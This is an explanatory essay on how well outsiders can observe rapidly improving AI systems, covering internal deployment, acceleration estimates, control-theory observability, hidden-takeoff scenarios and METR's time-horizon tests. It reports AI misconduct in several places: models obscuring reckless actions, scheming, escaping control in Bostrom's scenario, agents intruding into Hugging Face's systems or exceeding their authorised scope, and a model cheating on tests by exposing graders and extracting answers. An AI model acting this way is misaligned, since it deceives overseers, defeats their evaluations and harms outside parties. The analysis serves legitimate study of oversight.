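# What outside observers can see of advanced AI systems during rapid progress

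## What does it mean to observe a fast-improving AI system?

The observability of an AI system is the degree to which someone can work out what it can do and what it is doing from what they can measure. It depends heavily on who is looking. For example, the US company Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of its language model Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. By March 25, an engineer there could have spent a month setting it tasks, reading its output and comparing its test scores with those of older models. A regulator could know whatever Anthropic had chosen, or was legally required, to pass on. A newspaper reader had no way, short of luck, to know that the model existed. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had mistakenly left in a publicly searchable data store, and the company confirmed that it was testing its most capable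 model so far with a few early customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical document on the model's abilities and risks, followed on April 7, six weeks after the staff got access.

### The basic terms

An outside observer is anyone who has to judge an AI system without being part of it. This includes an engineer at Anthropic, which is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. She sees far more than a newspaper reader does, but she also has to infer the model's capabilities from its output.

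An agent is a model that takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot only answers questions and leaves any action to its user. Agents use tools such as a command line or a web browser, and work over many steps with limited human direction. Much of the difficulty in observing current systems comes from the shift from chatbots to agents, because an agent can do a great deal between human checks.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use only by the organisation that developed it. The paper notes that the internal copy may run with different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get. The released product is therefore only a rough guide to what the company's staff are using, and companies disclose little else about their internal use.

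The internal use that matters most here is AI research itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI R&D automation is the share of that work that AI systems do. At the low end, a model suggests hypotheses to a human researcher, and at the high end, teams of AI systems carry out every stage.

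If that share grows, a feedback loop becomes possible in which AI systems find software improvements that produce more capable AI systems, which then find further improvements. "Takeoff" usually means a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than before, in most accounts because of this loop, though there is no agreed threshold for how much faster. Chan and colleagues think at least some speed-up is plausible, but they also list reasons the loop might run slowly, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments and the difficulty of fitting AI tools into real work.

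Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Observability concerns the understanding, which automation makes easier in some ways and harder in others. AI systems leave logs, written reasoning and internal numerical records that human researchers do not, and a company can monitor an agent continuously, which would be unacceptable with a person. But automated researchers also produce more work per hour to review, and staff who no longer write the code themselves may lose the familiarity they need to spot errors. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and Chan and colleagues wrote their paper largely because the data to answer it did not exist.

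### Capabilities, actions and pace

People who ask what is going on inside an AI company may want to know what a system could do (its capabilities), what it did (its actions) or how fast both are changing (its pace). Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about another.

Observers infer an AI system's capabilities from its successes and failures on particular tasks, and a failure may only mean that the tester did not find the right way to ask. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that no monitor, human or artificial, can reliably foresee some capabilities of advanced systems before they appear. He counts a system as highly monitorable only if an observer can accurately predict its potential advanced capabilities for every possible input. Even if nobody ever meets that demanding standard, observers can still learn a good deal about what a given model can do now,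 which is what an operator or a regulator mostly needs.

Actions are easier to observe in one respect, because they are past events that a computer can record. A record of them can also show things that a capability test does not. In a passage of the Mythos system card that appears in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic wrote that its staff had come to use the model broadly, often with more freedom and less frequent human involvement than they gave earlier models. It also wrote that the model had on rare occasions taken reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and that earlier versions had in a few cases seemingly obscured having done so. A test of coding skill would have shown that the model was able to do such things, but only a record of its behaviour could show that it had done them. Nor can an observer infer from a spotless record that a model is unable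 to misbehave, since it may have had no occasion to. Yampolskiy draws a related distinction between predicting what a system is able to do and predicting what it will decide to do.

Pace is the hardest of the three for outsiders to observe because one observation isn't enough to measure it. Measuring a rate of improvement requires two comparable measurements at different dates, and measuring a change in that rate requires at least three. Observers usually summarize the change as an acceleration factor, which is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. Those who lack the latest measurements will calculate this factor incorrectly or late.

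In the autumn of 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had given an acceleration factor of 1.7 in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5, while METR arrived at 1.9 because it also counted newer models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three such models, with training runs that finished between July and October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the internal models rule this out. METR's estimate is less certain than that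 suggests, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes Anthropic's 1.7. The missing models would have mattered more for telling a one-off jump from a lasting change in speed than for estimating the factor itself.

People inside a company can also misjudge what its AI system has done. The forum post *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* includes Anthropic's account of the first weeks of internal use, when staff made several claims that Mythos had independently delivered a major research contribution. The claims did not hold up when the company investigated them. Anthropic attributed the advances behind the model to human research, based on interviews with the people involved. It called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive.

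### The control-theory definition

"Observability" comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term for systems whose internal state nobody can measure directly. A system is observable if its outputs over time, together with knowledge of how it evolves, are enough to determine its internal state. If two different internal states would always produce the same outputs, the system is unobservable.

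For a linear system the condition is exact. Let x(t) be the hidden state at step t, a list of n numbers. A matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and a matrix C describes which combination of the numbers an instrument picks up:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

The first reading is then y(0) = C x(0), the second is y(1) = CA x(0), the third is y(2) = CA² x(0), and so on. Each reading gives more equations in the same n unknowns, the entries of x(0). An observer who knows A and C can recover the state if and only if the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, meaning that the readings give n independent equations. Later readings add no independent equations, because higher powers of A are linear combinations of the lower ones.

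Two unknowns are enough to see how this works. Suppose that a company runs two research projects of sizes p and q, that the first grows by a factor a each quarter and the second by a factor b, and that outsiders see only the total. The first two totals are:

y(0) = p + q

y(1) = ap + bq

If a and b differ, an observer who knows them can solve for both projects:

p = (y(1) − b·y(0)) / (a − b)

q = y(0) − p

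With a = 2, b = 1.5 and totals of 100 and 165, the first project has size 30 and the second 70. If a = b, the second equation is a multiple of the first. For example, if both factors are 1.5, the totals are 100, 150 and 225 whether the split is 30 and 70 or 99 and 1, and more totals won't reveal which split is correct. An observer can therefore predict every future total perfectly without knowing the split, so a good forecasting record does not prove that anyone understands what is happening inside.

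Passing the rank test can also be of little practical use. If the factors are 1.51 and 1.50 and the true split is again 30 and 70, the second total is 150.3. Someone who receives it rounded to 150 will calculate a split of 0 and 100.

The observer also needed to know the growth factors a and b. If these are unknown but constant, the observer can work out both factors and both projects' sizes from four successive totals, but not which project is which. If the factors change every quarter, each new total adds one equation and two unknowns, so the unknowns increasingly outnumber the equations. This last case most resembles a takeoff, because growth rates change during a takeoff.

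Control theory is only a loose analogy for AI systems. Nobody can write down the matrix A for an AI company or for a model in use, and neither is linear. The system being observed can also influence the measurements, since a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and a company decides which results to publish. The largest difference is that measuring the whole state is enough in control theory but not for AI. A frontier developer can already read every number inside its own model, which makes the model fully observable to its staff in the formal sense, but they may still be unable to say what it can do. Working out the hidden state of an AI system therefore has to include interpreting it. It is still useful to ask, as in control theory, whether a very different internal situation would have produced the same reassuring measurement.

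### What each observer receives

Evidence about an AI system comes in several forms. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text. The chain of thought is the text a model writes as it reasons before it answers or acts, and a transcript is the full record of one agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Less direct evidence includes test scores, published reports such as system cards, and the product itself.

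The table shows what is typical for a model whose developer keeps the weights private, though agreements and laws vary a good deal. Government institutes that test models count as evaluators.

| | Operators (the developer's staff) | Outside evaluators | Regulators | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, within a restricted group | Rarely | No | No |
| Activations | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
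| Chain of thought | In full | Sometimes, by agreement | Rarely | What the product displays, often a summary |
| Transcripts | Whatever the company logs | Those of their own tests; others by agreement | Extracts, mostly after an incident | Their own sessions and published extracts |
| Test scores | All, including those of unreleased models | Their own and some internal ones | What developers report | What developers and testers publish |
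| Published reports | Yes, with the private versions | Yes, sometimes with a private version | Yes, with any filings the law requires | Yes |
| Released product | Yes | Yes, sometimes before release | Yes | Yes |

For open-weight models, which anyone may download, the first two rows change completely, and a university laboratory can compute the activations for itself.

Evaluators' access varies the most from case to case. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. By the autumn, METR was getting benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*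 (2026). But scores reveal much less about a model than access to the model itself, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

Evaluators also see more than they are allowed to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers had found most informative before publication. The researchers could share their broadest conclusions freely, but the public had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

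Observers sometimes see different versions of the same document. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers a private version of its August 2026 report alongside the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. The company publicly called the speed-up from AI significant but still short of a doubling. Its central estimate in the private version was just under a factor of two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The two wordings do not quite contradict each other, but a reader of the public version would have been more confident than the company was that the factor was below two.

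## Could rapid AI progress go unnoticed?

Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, but METR was free to say that AI was speeding up the company's research, so the public still found out. Outsiders would be worse off if no evaluator had access, or if outsiders had good evidence but couldn't agree on what it meant. People who write about AI have debated both possibilities for more than a decade, for most of that time without data that could settle either debate.

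### Three ways to miss a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a takeoff that the AI system itself conceals. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarizes his scenario in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. It then becomes the main force behind its own improvement, which causes an intelligence explosion, an extremely fast takeoff. In the third phase, covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes from human control. It acts openly only in the fourth phase.

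The scenario assumes that the AI has goals its operators don't share and that it can fool people who can read its records. Bostrom supposes abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. A much weaker system should deceive less consistently, which fits what developers saw in 2025 and 2026. Stix and colleagues mention controlled experiments in which models schemed incompetently, and Anthropic caught early versions of Mythos obscuring some of their reckless actions. Nobody can count any deceptions that went undetected. But even in Bostrom's scenario, the AI improves itself before it begins its covert preparation, so its operators would probably know that a takeoff was under way but be wrong about the AI's intentions.

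People could also miss a takeoff that nobody was hiding. Eliezer Yudkowsky raises this worry in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay announced in the *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who sat alone responded 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors feigning apathy responded only 10% of the time.

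Yudkowsky argues that people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does, so leaving becomes socially safe. He says AGI will have no such alarm, because every sign short of AGI itself "is always going to be arguable". For example, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could reasonably conclude that chess was easier for computers than they had thought, and that AI in general had not come much closer.

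His other argument applies more directly to outside observers. The timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in the field know, but most people predict it from what they know themselves. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three years later he oversaw the first one, at the University of Chicago. By then Fermi knew it would work, but a physicist outside the project had no more reason to expect it than in 1939.

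Yudkowsky predicted that people would find it acceptable to say AGI was ten years away only once the signs were blatant, "very soon before the end". That now looks doubtful. By the spring of 2025, according to Stix and colleagues, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had all publicly forecast AGI or something close to it by 2029. Unless the end is very soon, he underestimated how willing people would be to make such forecasts. His prediction about disagreement has held up better, because even in the autumn of 2026 the public data were compatible with both a one-off jump at Mythos and a lasting increase in the speed of progress.

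Stix and colleagues are concerned with a takeoff that a company's leaders know about and outsiders don't. Large advances in AI have usually needed more hardware, which is hard to hide. If AI researchers made of software could find better algorithms to run on the chips the company already had, this signal would disappear. The paper illustrates the possible speed with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less computing power a model needs to reach the same performance. Efficiency has been growing by a factor of about 3 a year. The paper supposes that AI raises this to 9, so that efficiency after t years is

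E(t) = E(0) × 9ᵗ

At a ninefold gain per year, the company makes what used to be a year's progress, a threefold gain, in six months (9^0.5 = 3). Stix and colleagues call this a tripling of the rate of progress, but progress is only twice as fast, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold gain per year, and a threefold gain would then take four months.

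This argument holds only if software progress can continue without much extra computing power for experiments, which Chan and colleagues doubted. Events in 2025 and 2026 don't test it, because the leading companies were rapidly building data centres throughout. Outside observers can see construction on that scale, but a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs internal research agents.

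### What a company would need to keep it secret

A company would first need a motive to hide its progress. Delaney and Acharya (2025) note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a company with a tool for speeding up AI research has little reason to sell it to rivals. Stix and colleagues add that a leading company may want to stay quiet so that others do not race harder. It might also fear that a foreign state would steal its work, or that its own government would shut it down or nationalize it. A government that saw the project as a military asset might also want secrecy, and could pay for it.

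Companies also have strong motives to publicize their progress. Publicity attracts staff and investors, and a company that hides its best work may lose both to a company that doesn't. But as AI takes over research, the benefits of secrecy mostly grow and the need to hire people shrinks, so companies might be open for years and then become secretive quite quickly. Their openness so far is therefore only moderate evidence about what they would do during a takeoff.

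Secrecy would also be difficult if hundreds of employees knew what was going on, but in this scenario AI does most of the research, and an AI workforce might be much better at keeping secrets. To get the same discretion from human researchers, a government would have to confine them to a facility for years, monitor every conversation, interrogate them regularly and perhaps feed them false news about the rest of the project. Most people would refuse to work there, and the rest would work badly. A company can easily run AI agents on a closed network, read everything they write and erase their memories. A small group of senior researchers could direct thousands of these agents while other AI systems watched the remaining staff's computers for signs of a leak. Most employees might know only about their own team's work.

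This assumes that AI can replace most of a research team and that the AI workers follow instructions. The first assumption was false in 2025, though agents have since taken on much more of the work. An incident in July 2026 casts doubt on the second. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the dates in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage. Agents that behave this way could expose a company that is trying to keep its progress secret.

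Nobody knows what an intelligence explosion would cost, and guesses span several orders of magnitude. If it cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, private investors could plausibly fund it. They have paid for other projects of that size, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A company that keeps its best model secret can still show investors the users and revenue they want by selling an older one. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If that is roughly right, a leading company could pay for a good deal of hidden work with revenue from its public models, and secrecy is less of an obstacle to financing than it was in 2025.

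Finally, the employees who knew would have to stay silent or fail to convince anyone. A researcher who posted that the intelligence explosion had started would sound like the many people who have exaggerated AI progress. To be believed, she would need evidence, such as logs of the model doing research on its own, or enough internal correspondence to show that management believed the explosion had started.

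An employee who speaks out might be wrong, as were the Anthropic staff who credited Mythos with major research contributions. If one of them had gone to a newspaper, they would have raised a false alarm in good faith, and the next employee to come forward would have found it harder to be taken seriously. Legal protection for whistleblowers makes it safer to speak but doesn't solve this problem.

### Why it might show anyway

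The best-known argument that outsiders would notice comes from AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. If he is right, people without access to a laboratory will be able to see that something extraordinary is happening.

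Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, though it would be very fast by any ordinary standard. He argues that because many people are trying to make AI as useful as possible, a system that can transform the world will have slightly worse predecessors that are still extremely valuable and have already changed the economy. He gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In a later comment that appears to be his, under the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, the chance rises to 40–50%, but almost all of it is for cases close to the boundary between slow and fast.

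The argument does not fully account for secrecy. It gives reasons to expect gradual improvement in capabilities at the frontier, but this improvement will show up in the economy only if someone sells the intermediate systems. If a company uses each new model internally and releases only every third one, outsiders can see large jumps even when progress inside the company is smooth.

The economic signal is also faint so far. OpenAI's revenue run rate has passed US$40 billion (*The Business Times*, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Together with Anthropic's reported $65 billion, that is about a thousandth of world output. This is enormous growth for two young companies, and it is publicly reported. But METR found a marked acceleration at Anthropic while the world economy was nowhere near a four-year doubling. Christiano's signal may still arrive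 before an economic explosion, as it is supposed to, but it comes too late to alert a regulator that AI research has begun to speed up.

A similar argument applies to commercial pressure, on a smaller scale. A company that holds a model back loses sales to competitors, and cheap models that are nearly as good limit what it can gain from a private lead. Competition also means that few companies have the resources for a takeoff, so a government would know which ones to watch. Commercial pressure led companies to release models throughout 2025 and 2026, but it did not determine when they released them or to whom. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview and OpenAI shelved a finished flagship model while demand for both companies' products was growing very quickly.

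Leaks are the other reason to doubt that secrets last. A leak revealed Mythos only a month after Anthropic's staff got the model. Delaney and Acharya report that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They also describe a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers designed their models. As the hacker's case shows, information can leave a company without reaching the public. A foreign intelligence agency that discovered a takeoff would have good reason to keep it secret. Leaks also tend to reveal only that a model exists. To learn how much faster the company was now improving its models, a sceptical outsider would need a series of comparable measurements.

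The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether hidden progress would matter much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products and the adoption of those products. They think sudden improvements in methods are "certainly possible", but they think the benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, which is slow. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to get much benefit from electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but the essay cites an estimate that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. On this view, even a very capable model changes little while it stays in the laboratory, and the public will have years to watch its use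 spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the wider economy has held up reasonably well. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no higher a share than a year earlier. But an AI company that uses its own model for research is also deploying it, and it faces weaker versions of most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. No regulator has to approve the use, the data is already in-house, and the staff know the tool better than any customer could. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. That figure is weak evidence of how much faster the research went, but it shows how quickly a company can adopt its own technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI development to increase gradually, but outsiders could still have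 difficulty seeing gradual automation inside a single company.

Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions that could turn out wrong, which Yudkowsky complained that sceptics rarely do. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. This matters for hidden models because a very persuasive one could have large effects with few users. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests because people often give to charity voluntarily. So the prediction has not been refuted as worded, though I expect fewer people would bet on it now than in 2025.

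### The gap between internal and public models

Companies already use models that the public can't, and the known delays range from six weeks to more than a year. In the table below, the cases before 2025 come from Stix and colleagues, who collected them from company statements and press reports. The Olympiad case comes from Delaney and Acharya. The mathematics manuscripts are in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), and Reuters covered GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

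| Model | Inside the company | Outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Anthropic model | As capable as ChatGPT by May 2022, according to an employee | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Available for six months before release | Released in March 2023 |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Finished in late 2022 | Made public in early 2024 |
| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | Gold-medal level in mathematics by summer 2025 | Result public by August 2025, with release still months away |
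| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Staff access from February 24, 2026 | Leak on March 26, restricted release on April 7 |
| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | Behind a claimed result in September 2026 | 722 manuscripts on October 6, with the model still unreleased |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | In internal tests by September 2026 | Planned for October, shelved according to reports of September 28 |

In most of the recent cases, people knew about the model before they could use it, often because the company had advertised what the model could do. This counts against the idea that companies already routinely hide their best work. But it is weak evidence against a secret takeoff, because a successfully hidden model would not be in the table.

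The 722 manuscripts let outsiders learn something about a model they have no access to. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, so a mathematician can confirm those results without trusting OpenAI. The company says the others could contain errors. A correct proof shows that the model could produce it, with whatever help it had. But outsiders can't tell from these successes how many problems the model failed on, what each attempt cost or whether it can do anything comparable outside mathematics.

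OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests. Most people would want a company to do that, and a delay can also help outsiders prepare. Delaney and Acharya suggest using it as an "adaptation buffer", in which, for example, cybersecurity firms get early access and fix weaknesses before attackers can use a similar model. But the delay also leaves people without early access with an outdated picture of what AI can do.

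### How much a delay hides

The size of that error is easy to estimate. If a company's models improve at a steady pace and reach the public after a fixed delay, then

hidden gap = pace × delay

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a pace of about 15 points a year on Epoch's capabilities index. At that pace, a delay of four months, which is between the six weeks for Mythos and the six months for GPT-4, would produce a gap of 5 points. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, the gap grows to 9.5 points. For comparison, Epoch's scores for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and GPT-5, from August 2025, are less than 8 points apart. This calculation of the gap is an illustration and not a measurement of any company's lead, because METR did not derive its factor from Epoch's index.

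The public is now nearly twice as far behind the company in this example, even though the company is no more secretive and still releases its models after four months. To keep the gap at 5 points, it would have to cut the delay to about two months, which would leave less time to test models that were improving faster than before.

The real gap is usually larger than the formula gives, because companies release models at intervals. If a company releases one every three months, its best public model is seven months behind just before the next release. The gap is then 8.75 points at the old pace and about 16.6 at the new pace.

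A fixed delay at least gives outsiders the right curve, only late. If the delay itself gets longer, they will also misjudge the pace. Suppose that it lengthens by r months every month. The pace that outsiders see is then

visible pace = true pace × (1 − r)

With a true pace of 28.5 points a year and r = 0.47, the visible pace is 15 points a year, the same as before the speed-up. After a year, the delay has grown from 4 months to almost 10, and the gap from 9.5 points to 23. Someone with only release dates and test scores would conclude that progress had not sped up. To find the mistake, they would need to know when the company's staff first used each model, a date that Anthropic disclosed for Mythos.

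## Do tests still show what a system can do?

The estimates of how far the public lags behind a company assumed that every model's test score accurately measured its abilities. But a score also depends on how hard the testers worked, what software they gave the model, how long they let it run and whether it recognised the test. As a result, even someone with full access to a company's newest model could misjudge what it can do.

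### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model doesn't cheat, its test score is a lower bound on its capability. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. Testers try to raise the bound through elicitation, which includes looking for better prompts and tools, allowing more time and computing power, and removing safeguards that make the model refuse.

Running time alone can decide a test's result. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6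 hours and $429 per success. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures. AISI also noted that better software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it couldn't do the task.

The result is a lower bound on what the models can do to this network under the conditions AISI set. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore gives no bound on what they could do to a real company with a competent security team.

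Testers can also raise a score in ways unrelated to capability, such as tuning their prompts on the tasks they will report. To avoid this, METR tunes on a separate, small development set, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff use this set to choose a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Afterwards they check whether it cheated and whether it had a large enough budget of tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

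Safety controls can limit how much of a model's ability a test reveals. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had taken action against real people during a cyber test. AISI had given them access because a real attacker would have it. By October 1 it had tightened its controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The tighter controls make the tests safer, but the tests may now reveal less of what a model could do on the open internet.

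### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks give a percentage, which is a poor measure of how hard the tasks were. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a script from four file names, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours.

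The first step is to time people. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded (two hours, if the times were one hour and four hours). Outside the very short tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Because failures are left out, a task that most people fail and a few finish quickly will look short. The contractors' lack of context, on the other hand, makes tasks look longer. When METR gave contractors problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee.

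Next, Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and scored every run as a success or a failure. They then fitted a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success p on a task that takes people a time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results. When t = h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β = 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to

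p = h / (h + t)

A model with h = 60 minutes would then succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. For other slopes,

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. Claude Opus 4.5 had a much flatter curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, almost 11 times shorter. The 50% horizon was the longest METR had recorded, but the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models. Opus 4.5 would therefore have been a large improvement for someone who can try several times and keep the best result, but only a small one for someone who needs reliable work.

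The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have even odds on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, according to METR.

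Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against release dates and found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They were more confident in this trend than in any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon. But the trend also depends on the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the suite with version 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though both estimates used mostly the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes came mainly from the new tasks and random noise, and partly from new testing software. An outsider who compared old estimates for GPT-4 with new ones for GPT-5 could have mistaken these changes for extra progress.

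### How the time horizon reached its ceiling

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need tasks that it often fails. Version 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for 5 of these and estimated the rest. In January, METR already warned that there were few tasks left that the latest models could not do.

Mythos Preview used up most of the range that METR's tests could still measure. METR added an early version to its chart on May 8, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer horizons are hard to tell apart because they produce similar success rates. Under the formula with β = 1, a model with a horizon of 100 hours succeeds on 93% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 1,000 hours succeeds on 99%. With 31 long tasks, a tester could easily mistake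 one model for the other.

The few long tasks also gave cheating a large influence. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

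| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The first is still useful as a cautious lower bound, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. The last measures how well the model can get a high score by any means. METR's own test could no longer show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other models, so METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that it was not.

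METR has since added much longer tasks to its tests, which raises the ceiling on what they can measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published this update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one work week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

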